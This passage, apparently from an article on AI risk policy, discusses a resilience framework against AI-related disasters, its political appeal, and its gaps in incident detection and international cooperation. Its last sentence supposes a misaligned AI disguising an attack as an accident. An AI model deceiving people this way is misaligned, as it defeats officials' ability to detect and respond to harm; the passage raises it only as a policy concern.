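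Gruetzemacher calls resilience easier to achieve politically than slowing AI development, because work on it can start now and it helps in other disasters. Ukraine's unfinished plans and Steffenson's account of company incentives suggest that resilience is still hard to achieve. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that the framework leaves out how to detect an incident and largely sets aside cooperation between countries. Officials would first have to tell an accident from an attack, which Cloudflare's engineers initially failed to do, and a misaligned AI would have reason to disguise an attack as an accident.
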